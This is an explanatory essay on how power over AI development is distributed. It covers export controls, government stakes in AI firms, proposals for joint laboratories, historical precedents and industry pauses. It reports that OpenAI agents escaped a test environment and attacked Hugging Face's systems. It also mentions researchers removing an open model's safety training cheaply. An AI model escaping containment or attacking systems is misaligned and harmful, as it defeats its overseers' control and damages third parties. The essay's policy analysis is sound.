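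The three commitments resemble the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Under that law, independent directors hire a listed company's auditor, a public board inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord is voluntary and has no such penalties. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception, and investors could sue a listed company that misled them about its controls. But a company that openly withdrew from the accord would probably face neither action.

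The attorneys general of Delaware and California have a stronger position at OpenAI than the accord gives anyone. They are outside the company, voters can replace them, and they can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. But they can't appoint a director or halt a model themselves. Their power depends on OpenAI's origins as a charity, so they have no comparable power at Anthropic, Google or xAI.

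The accord could lead to firmer rules. Jay Clayton, who heads the president's Super Intelligence Force, has until about 1 February 2027 to recommend how to oversee AI, and MeriTalk reports that his group is considering mandatory incident reports. Mandatory reports would give the government an enforceable right to information, but it would still need a separate power, such as licensing, to stop a release.

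## Can governments shift power over AI between countries?

Even if the United States licensed new models, Canadians and Indians would have no say in which ones its officials approved. Other governments have therefore started funding their own AI developers, and some researchers want groups of countries to run a joint laboratory. The US government has mostly tried to keep its lead by denying China advanced chips.

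### How the chip controls have changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, decides who abroad may buy advanced American technology. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to sell China the best AI chips and the machines for making them, and it normally refused to grant them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with connections between chips slowed to just within the limits. In October 2023 BIS stopped sales of the H800 with new rules, which reinforced the 2022 controls, according to its *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*.

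In January 2025, the Biden administration extended licensing worldwide through its AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes a tiered system with 18 countries, including Canada and France, in the top tier. India and the United Arab Emirates faced limits on how many chips they could buy. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

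President Trump then relaxed the controls on China. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there in exchange for a 25 percent fee, JD Supra (2026) reports. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and lets the agency decide case by case whether to license sales of advanced chips to China. The seller must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their chips, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Sales of a chip to China can't exceed half of its sales in the United States, so China can get at most a third of the two countries' combined total.

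The government collects its 25 percent through a chip tariff that is separate from the rule but uses the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). A tariff applies only to imports, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States on their way to China. Chinese officials reportedly worry that this detour could introduce hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

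Few of the chips have reached Chinese data centres. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences from December 2025 to May 2026 that officials had marked "Approved, not shipped". In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. Nvidia did sell China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 percent of its data-centre revenue, but then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China.

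Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as demand in China fell. A rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The same training would take roughly five months on 750 chips, so the limit would delay a project of that size but not prevent it. Training one of today's largest models on so few chips would be impractical.

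The new rule may not survive a challenge in court. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to say that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, and it had asked Congress for a law that would cover it.

### Did the controls limit China's compute?

China had just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and its share was shrinking. This is good evidence that US export controls worked, because Chinese companies had money and wanted Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of funds. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security also said its controls had hindered China's production of chips and AI, although it was judging its own policy.

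The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret because some of China's current chip shortage is its own government's choice. Beijing has so far kept out the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 for most calculations, so these chips would add roughly three quarters to the computing power Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping.

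Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips instead of American ones, and the American controls have probably made that easier. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who lobbied against the controls, said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei gained customers who had previously preferred Nvidia. But China set up a national fund to build its chip industry in 2014, long before the controls, so it would have tried to replace American chips anyway. Controls on chipmaking machines also keep Chinese companies from buying ASML's most advanced models, which has limited how many chips China can make.

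The controls may also have encouraged more efficient models. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow connections between H800 chips, and their V3 model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. But American developers want to save compute too, and researchers at Google helped develop this kind of design years earlier. The controls may have had more influence on the decision to publish weights, since a company with too few chips to serve many customers has more to gain from letting others run its models.

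The controls seem to have reduced China's supply of compute much more than the quality of its models, which are only a few months behind. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) accepted that controls encourage smuggling, domestic chips and models that need less compute, but thought the controls were still worthwhile because China was years, if not decades, from making its own advanced chips. If China makes them sooner than he expected, the controls will have given the United States a temporary lead while helping China build a strong chip industry.

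### Who gains power from an export ban

An export ban can change who controls AI development because it slows some developers and not others. Suppose one country has 80 units of compute and another has 20. If both lose half, the second still has 20 percent of the total. If an export ban halves only the second country's compute, that country has 10 units out of 90, or about 11 percent. A US ban also gives American officials a veto over who can buy compute, the main input to AI development.

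Power over that veto can shift within the government. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, unnamed sources say that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. By contrast, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the November rule.

American cloud companies may also gain from the same rule, which is aimed at China, because it could increase their share of compute in Southeast Asia. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while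 a Malaysian competitor would need one.

### What Canada and Germany get from Cohere

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced on 29 October 2026 that Canada would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds models for businesses and governments. He said the most powerful models were concentrated in a few companies and countries, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). The money is part of a planned C$7 billion funding round that would value Cohere at C$35.7 billion. At that price, the full investment would buy about 4.5 percent of the company, but the government has not said how much it will own, according to HeadTopics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake*.

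Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told BetaKit that the deal gives the country "a seat at the table to control and build this technology", but the published commitments are more modest. Cohere must keep its headquarters and incorporation in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs and spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing infrastructure by 2030, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. Ottawa will pay in stages as Cohere meets its targets. Solomon named jobs and revenue as the important ones in BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. Ottawa can withhold money if Cohere hires too few people, but it has announced no right to decide what Cohere builds or when it releases a model. BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment* (2026) reports that some industry experts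 have criticised the opaque terms.

Germany may have obtained more formal control for much less money. Its government plans to buy a stake in Cohere for one euro. NewsBreak's *Germany investing symbolic €1 stake in Canadian AI firm Cohere* reports that the stake carries extensive special rights, including guarantees meant to protect "digital sovereignty". The exact rights are not public, but if they include a veto over moving the company or its technology abroad, they would work like the golden share in US Steel.

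Germany's interest comes from Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha, which many had seen as the German answer to OpenAI. Aleph Alpha gave up building large language models in 2024, and its founder argued at the time that a purely European model was no longer a viable business, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. Cohere has more money but is still small compared with the leading AI companies. The C$7 billion round is worth about US$5 billion, a tenth of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026.

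The merged company can reduce its dependence on American cloud services. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, is leading the funding round and will host Cohere's systems in its own cloud. But Nvidia is also an investor in Cohere, and Schwarz's data centres need chips from Nvidia or one of its few competitors. Canada and Germany will have more control over where their data is stored and whether a model remains available, but little control over the supply of new chips.

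### India, the Gulf and France

India's government has mainly contributed computer time. In 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model and gave the company access to 4,096 H100s for six months. That was enough for a useful model in Indian languages, but it was less than half a percent of the compute Anthropic used at the end of that year. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) cites reports that the government may take a small stake in Sarvam in return for its support. He thinks states should hold such stakes without the power to direct a company's models, because a government could use that power for surveillance or to favour its own firms. A stake on those terms would give India income from Sarvam but no control over it.

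The Gulf states can afford far more. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which builds data centres and models, and the United Arab Emirates has backed both a domestic developer, G42, and an investment fund with shares in OpenAI and xAI. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. G42 had removed Chinese equipment from its systems to satisfy American officials before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024. The Gulf states' wealth has made them important owners of compute, but the United States still has a say in how they use it and whom they work with.

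France's state investment bank, Bpifrance, owns a minority stake in Mistral, the country's leading model developer. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so French ministries could keep using those models if a foreign buyer took over the company. Mistral also runs its own data centre near Paris, with Nvidia chips. Its largest outside investor is ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, which bought about 11 percent in 2025. That investment links Mistral to one of the few parts of the chip supply chain that Europe controls, but it doesn't give Mistral a supply of chips.

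The United States keeps some control over chips that other countries own, because the November rule can apply to chips already in foreign data centres. If a French or Indian operator starts renting enough of them to a Chinese company, it needs American permission. The chips also become outdated within a few years, and the United States can refuse to license their replacements.

### Proposals for a joint laboratory

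Countries that can't afford a frontier developer alone might build one together. Many proposals are modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954 to share the cost of accelerators that most of them could not have afforded alone. Each member pays according to its national income and has one vote on the council. CERN does no military work and makes its results public. An AI laboratory with the same rules would give smaller countries a binding vote over a frontier model.

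Belfield thinks this model would not suit frontier AI, because it has military uses and member states would fear espionage. His plan, which he wrote in 2024 and posted online in 2025, has four institutions:

- National regulators would review training runs above a compute threshold.
- An international agency would check that each country was enforcing its rules.
- A chip agreement would deny advanced chips to countries that did not take part.
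- The United States, its allies and leading companies would train frontier models in a joint project.

The project would resemble the programme that built the F-35 fighter jet, in which allies shared the costs but the United States was in charge. Belfield considers giving each member an equal vote, or votes in proportion to its contribution, but thinks Washington would more likely make the decisions and consult the others. The allies' main power would be their ability to leave, which would matter most for the Netherlands and Taiwan because the project would need their companies. Belfield also describes chips that would start a training run only after every party had approved it electronically. He suggests these chips to discourage smuggling, but they could also give each ally a real veto.

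If the project went well, Belfield would eventually bring in the remaining private developers by having the most advanced chips sold first, and perhaps only, to the project. He admits that this would concentrate power, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He argues in defence that rising costs are already concentrating it, and that Congress and the courts could oversee a joint project. In his own judgement, it ranks above private and purely national projects on five of seven criteria, including legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility. The plan would transfer power from companies to governments, and mostly to one government.

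Belfield's plan also relies on access to chips to persuade countries to accept inspections. China's refusal of the H200s weakens that part of the plan, since a country that turns down chips offered without inspections is unlikely to accept inspections to get them. The incentive might still work on India, Brazil or the Gulf states, which have no chip industries comparable to China's.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

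In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. An international authority would own or manage the world's uranium and every plant that could make fuel for bombs, and it would have the right to inspect countries. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

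The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with a ban on atomic weapons first and inspections later, and insisted on keeping its veto. Its position was partly self-serving, because it already had a secret bomb programme, but its objections had some basis. The United States and its allies had a majority at the United Nations, so they could probably have controlled the authority. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own work while the Americans kept their bombs and their knowledge. A UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

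### What Urenco and Airbus did differently

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to create Urenco, which enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. At the time, the United States supplied nearly all the enriched uranium that Western reactors used. All three countries had been developing centrifuges, which spin uranium to separate out the useful form, and they combined their programmes. A committee of the three governments supervises the technology and has to agree unanimously. Each country has a one-third stake in the company, and German utilities hold Germany's. Urenco became one of the world's largest suppliers and now runs a plant in New Mexico. But A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan in 1975, and Pakistan used them in its bomb programme.

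Airbus began as a response to American dominance of another market, passenger aircraft. France and West Germany set up the consortium in 1970 with half the shares each, and companies from Spain and Britain later joined. Governments lent it money that it had to repay only if its planes sold. Sales were poor at first, but the governments were willing to wait, and in 1999, after almost thirty years, Airbus won more orders than Boeing for the first time. It has been Boeing's main rival ever since. The World Trade Organization later found that some of the European support broke trade rules, as did some of the American support for Boeing.

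| | Baruch Plan | Urenco | Airbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries it needed at the start | The United States, the Soviet Union and most others | Three allies | Two allies |
| Protection against being outvoted | No veto over punishment | Unanimous decisions | Equal shares at first |
| Effect on the market leader | Would have lost its monopoly | Gained a competitor | Gained a competitor |
| Source of income | UN members | Power companies | Airlines |

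Urenco and Airbus could start without their strongest rival's consent. Their founders were already allies, brought comparable skills, and did not have to accept decisions made by a hostile majority. Both companies sold products that customers wanted, so they eventually needed less public money. The Baruch Plan would have failed if even one major power had refused, and it depended on the Soviet Union trusting the country it feared most.

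These cases give more support to a joint laboratory that competes with existing developers than to one that replaces them. The first stages of Belfield's plan are fairly similar to Urenco, because they involve only allies and build up gradually. But the United States already leads in AI and would have to invite partners into a project it could dominate, whereas Urenco's founders started as rough equals. The final stage, a single project, would require American companies to give up their independence. It would also leave out China, which would keep developing its own models.

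A joint AI company may also need to grow faster than Airbus did, because a frontier model is out of date within a year, while an airliner can sell for decades. Cohere is perhaps the closest thing to an Airbus for AI so far, but its partners are less equal. Aleph Alpha's owners were due to get only about 10 percent of the merged company, according to a Handelsblatt report in CNA's *Canada's AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe*. Canada and Germany also haven't announced a joint committee like Urenco's. Germany might put in much more money, though. *Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere* reports that the funds for a larger stake could come from a secret €4 billion budget item, which the press had expected Germany to spend on shares in Urenco.

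Airbus also shows that a successful joint company can still depend partly on the leading country. Its first plane used American engines, and in 2016 its planes still contained so many American parts that it needed the US government's permission to sell them to Iran. The United States withdrew that permission in 2018, after Airbus had delivered only three planes. A European or Canadian laboratory that used Nvidia chips would face the same problem with fewer alternatives, since Airbus could buy many of its engines from Rolls-Royce in Britain.

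## Do measures that slow AI also change who holds power?

Slowing the leading developers might give a joint laboratory, or any other newcomer, a chance to catch up, but some slowing measures would make the leaders harder to catch.

### Three ways to shift power by slowing down

A rule can shift power by imposing fixed costs, as in the earlier example where a compliance cost drove out the smallest of five developers. This happens when the rule doesn't exempt small companies and the cost is high compared with their revenue.

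A rule that applies only to the leading AI companies helps smaller competitors if they are close enough behind to win customers while the leaders comply. It achieves little if the nearest exempt company is years behind, or if a leader can move the work to an affiliate the rule doesn't cover.

Delay can also let followers catch up, depending on what the rule restricts. Suppose the leader is four months ahead. If only the leader stops for six weeks, its lead falls to about two and a half months. If everyone stops for six weeks, the lead is still four months. But if nobody may exceed the leader's current capability for a year, the followers reach that level after four months and the lead disappears. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing in roughly this last way, as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level. These figures assume that the followers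 have enough chips and skill to make progress without new models from the leader to copy.

A delay also gives legislatures, courts and public laboratories time to act, but they can use that time only if they have a plan and the authority to carry it out before the delay ends.

### What Europe's privacy law did to small companies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, is the best-measured example of a costly rule affecting market concentration. It restricts how companies handle personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

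In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside suppliers that websites use to sell advertising, measure their audience or host videos. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be visiting from France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers, and concentration among suppliers had risen by 17 percent. Websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook.

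Websites dropped the small suppliers, perhaps because they thought a large supplier had a better product or was less likely to get them into legal trouble. The small suppliers themselves did not necessarily find the law too expensive.

Most of the effect faded within months, and by the end of 2018 the number of suppliers and their overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels. But in advertising, which regulators had watched most closely, concentration rose by 25 percent at first and was still 6 percent higher at the end of the year. The later figures are less reliable, because websites had been adding suppliers for years and the study had no clean comparison group. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have relaxed once the risk seemed low. Stricter enforcement might have made the effect last longer.

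Phone apps seem to have suffered more. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They estimated that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Because the store is global, they had no comparison group of similar apps unaffected by the law, and other changes to the store could explain part of the drop. Their app counts also don't show how much market share the largest companies gained. But the fall in new apps suggests that a law like GDPR may reduce entry, the third question in the four-part test.

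### Size thresholds in AI laws

The GDPR's main duties apply to companies of every size, while recent American AI laws mostly spare small developers. The strictest duties in California's 2025 AI safety law apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Audit laws such as Illinois SB 315 also use a size threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recommend regulating large developers as companies instead of individual models. They argue that thresholds based on training compute soon go out of date, and that much of the risk now comes from the software around a model and the computing power used to run it.

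A threshold protects small companies but can burden a company that has just crossed it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The same annual cost would be 40 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. A law need not require such an expensive evaluation, and a legislature could make the requirements grow with revenue.

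The GDPR study points to another risk that exempting small developers from audits would not remove. A bank or hospital worried about its own liability might prefer a developer that has passed an official audit. Small developers would then have to pay for audits the law does not require, or lose those customers.

### Two moratoria on genetic engineering

In July 1974 a group of scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The group worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Scientists generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which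 funded much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines applied to institutions that took NIH money, but not to private companies.

Grace mentions this moratorium as one of her examples of restraint. It held back valuable research but didn't change who controlled the field. Scientists decided when to stop, when to start again and what precautions to take, and then their main funder made the precautions official.

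Things went differently in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, and in July 1976 the city council halted such work for three months, then later extended the halt. The city appointed a review board of residents who did not work in the field, including a nurse and a businessman. The board questioned scientists on both sides for months and in January 1977 recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards.

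The board's report was formally advisory, but the council made it law in February. The ordinance also covered private laboratories, which the NIH guidelines did not, and set up a permanent committee to oversee the work. This gave the city a continuing say over research that scientists and NIH had previously controlled.

Each moratorium lasted about seven months, so length does not explain the difference. The Cambridge council had legal authority over the laboratories, and it gave outsiders a specific job to finish before the riskier work could resume. But a scientist could have done the same experiments in another city. AI companies could avoid a local rule even more easily, since they can train a model in almost any data centre.

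### The pauses of 2026

The AI companies' own pauses in 2026 were closer to Asilomar. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause training, and that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

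Anthropic has postponed the start of its next model's main training phase from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of reporting from elsewhere. The company has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had launched two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a report on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

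Both companies' pauses were marginal measures, because nobody outside either company gained a say over when training could restart. They could still affect competition. Anthropic's six-week delay is about a third of the four-month gap between the best models and the best open-weight ones, and Google has released four new models since mid-October, by Freedom Bunker's count. But Anthropic can still make progress during the delay, since its researchers can keep working on methods for the next model.

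Pauses on data centres affect the balance of power differently because they limit the supply of compute. When Texas paused grid approvals for data centres, companies with working sites could still use them and replace old chips with faster ones. A newcomer without a site would have to rent from one of those companies or build in another state. A nationwide freeze would therefore help the hyperscalers keep their 71 percent share of the world's AI compute, at least against American competitors.

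The effect also depends on how a freeze ends. If officials go back to the old queue, the companies with the most applications will probably get most of the new capacity. If they reserve some of it for public laboratories or small developers, the freeze will have led to a structural measure. Residents near a proposed site would gain a say only if approval required their consent.

### What Amodei's three steps would change

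*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes three steps to slow the whole AI industry. Amodei argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable group of agents could do far more damage than the one that attacked Hugging Face. None of the steps would change who owns the developers, but some versions of them would give someone a new veto.

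| Step | Result of the four-part test | Who might gain power |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators work inside each company | Marginal, unless someone can stop a model because of what they find | A regulator, if it has that authority |
| Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed | Marginal if voluntary, structural if binding | The leading companies as a group, or a government that sets the limits |
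| Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | Marginal if each government only uses its existing powers | An international inspectorate, if it can halt training |

Anthropic has already started the first step. Six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, have had access similar to employees' since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the access falls short of what the company promised, partly because Anthropic wants to protect its trade secrets.

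Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic can report a danger, and bad publicity might persuade the company to stop, but the evaluator can't force it to.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step. Lawfare warns that a coordinated pause would be illegal, whatever its purpose, if a court saw it as an agreement to restrict output. The risk depends partly on how firmly the companies commit themselves. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop work and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. They describe several versions, from voluntary pauses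 to a legal requirement.

A binding agreement between companies would change who controls AI development, because each company would gain some control over its rivals, but the public would gain none. A legal requirement could instead let a government agency decide when work resumed. Amodei says that regulating all US frontier companies would be the most effective method, but because laws take time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

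The third step includes possible agreements with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One would limit how fast AI can improve itself. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* contrasts this limit with Cold War limits on missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre training a more powerful model looks much the same from outside as one answering questions. Each country would probably have to admit inspectors, and giving them the power to stop a training run would raise many of the objections that defeated the Baruch Plan.

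Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he now wants the government to be able to block models it considers unsafe. This would be a structural change because it would give the government a veto. He also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, and that an agency be able to extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Since the proposed wait would apply to models that advance the frontier, companies further behind could keep using their own models for research.

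Representative Greg Casar wants to pass a bill with Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. The ban would be much stricter than Amodei's proposals, but unless it created a new regulator, today's AI companies would still control every other kind of AI.

### Time for structural measures

Slowing AI could allow time for structural measures that would otherwise come too late. The Google search case took five years to produce a remedy, the AT&T case took almost ten to produce a breakup, and Europe's gigafactories are still years away. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of the world's AI compute keeps rising in the meantime, the companies will be harder for Congress to control in 2029 than in 2027.

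Amodei hopes slowing down could gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. He mainly wants the time for safety research, but he also thinks society needs it to decide how to use the technology. Two years might be enough to pass a law or get a public laboratory running, but six weeks would be too short unless a proposal was already close to passing.

A pause that lasts until an outside body has finished its work can give those it stops a reason to cooperate with that body, as well as providing time. Harvard had such a reason to cooperate with the Cambridge review board because the city was holding up its experiments. Similarly, Congress could forbid the largest training runs until a new agency was ready to review them. The companies would then lose money every week they delayed the agency.

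The new Congress might be more willing to try this. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, after most federal legislation stalled under the Republicans. But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto any bill, so a voluntary pause could easily end with no law in place.

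### When a pause protects the leaders

Karpf (2026) points out that the company asking everyone to slow down is currently ahead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan easier for companies to accept, but it also protects the companies that already lead. During the slowdown, they could keep selling their existing models without a rival releasing something much better, and they would still be ahead when it ended.

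The American Conservative expects Amodei's plan to create a cartel, with rules that only large companies can afford to follow. This is plausible if the rules apply to everyone, but less so if they exempt small developers, as California's law does. Anthropic's delay also doesn't fit the cartel theory well, because the company began it without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

Who benefits from a pause would depend on its rules. If it applied only to companies at the frontier, open-weight developers might close much of their four-month gap with those companies. If it also required open-weight developers to get approval for every new model, or banned them from publishing weights, it could preserve the leaders' advantage.

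A government could reduce the risk of a cartel by deciding how long the pause lasts, rather than leaving that to the companies. But the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to gain control of their regulators. An AI agency would be especially vulnerable to this if it had to rely on the companies for chips, staff and knowledge of their models. It would need its own computers and experts to judge independently whether a pause should end.

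## Could spreading power over AI make it more dangerous?

An independent agency would add another body with power over AI, and many structural measures would add laboratories, owners or countries with their own models. That worries people who think AI is dangerous no matter who controls it. Other people worry more about a small group using AI to take power permanently, and they think AI is safer when more groups have power over it.

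### The two arguments

The case for keeping AI development in a few hands has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could help people cause mass harm, or could cause it by accident.
2. Every additional developer or user is another chance for this to happen.
3. Developers neglect safety to stay ahead of their rivals, and they neglect it more when they have more rivals.
4. A few developers can agree on limits more easily than many can.

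The case for spreading AI development has three:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power needs many people to cooperate, and AI could replace those people.
2. The fewer developers there are, the easier it is for one company, leader or state to get exclusive use of the best systems.
3. Power seized this way could last, because the new rulers would no longer depend on anyone who could remove them.

All seven premises could be true. A policy that changed the number of developers would then reduce one danger and increase the other.

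### Misuse of open models

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) define misuse as deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. They worry that one motivated person with an AI system could do what used to take a team of experts. If so, the danger grows with the number of people who can use a capable model without supervision.

Open weights make supervision very difficult. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Offenders have also used open image models, which they can run on their own computers, to make sexual images of children.

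People misuse closed models too, but the developer can intervene. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had used a downloaded model, nobody could have cut off its access.

It is harder to show how much harm open models add. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that researchers should compare what people can do with open models to what they could already do with closed models or a search engine. Most of the studies they reviewed had not done this. Models have improved a great deal since then, which limits how reassuring that finding is.

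This evidence supports restricting the publication of dangerous weights more than limiting the number of developers. One developer that publishes its weights could enable more misuse than five that keep theirs closed. But keeping weights closed protects the public only if nobody steals them. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders.

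### How competition could reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes a mathematical model of the racing argument. Several teams with different levels of skill compete to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be harmless if it wins. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins.

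If the teams know one another's skill, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its advantage in skill over the next team and e measures hostility. Hostility ranges from close to 0, when a team hardly minds who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster. The runner-up will reduce its own safety until winning is no better than letting the leader win, so the leader's advantage limits how careful it can be.

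Adding teams usually reduces that advantage. If each team's skill is a random number between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). The average chance of disaster is then:

| Hostility (e) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
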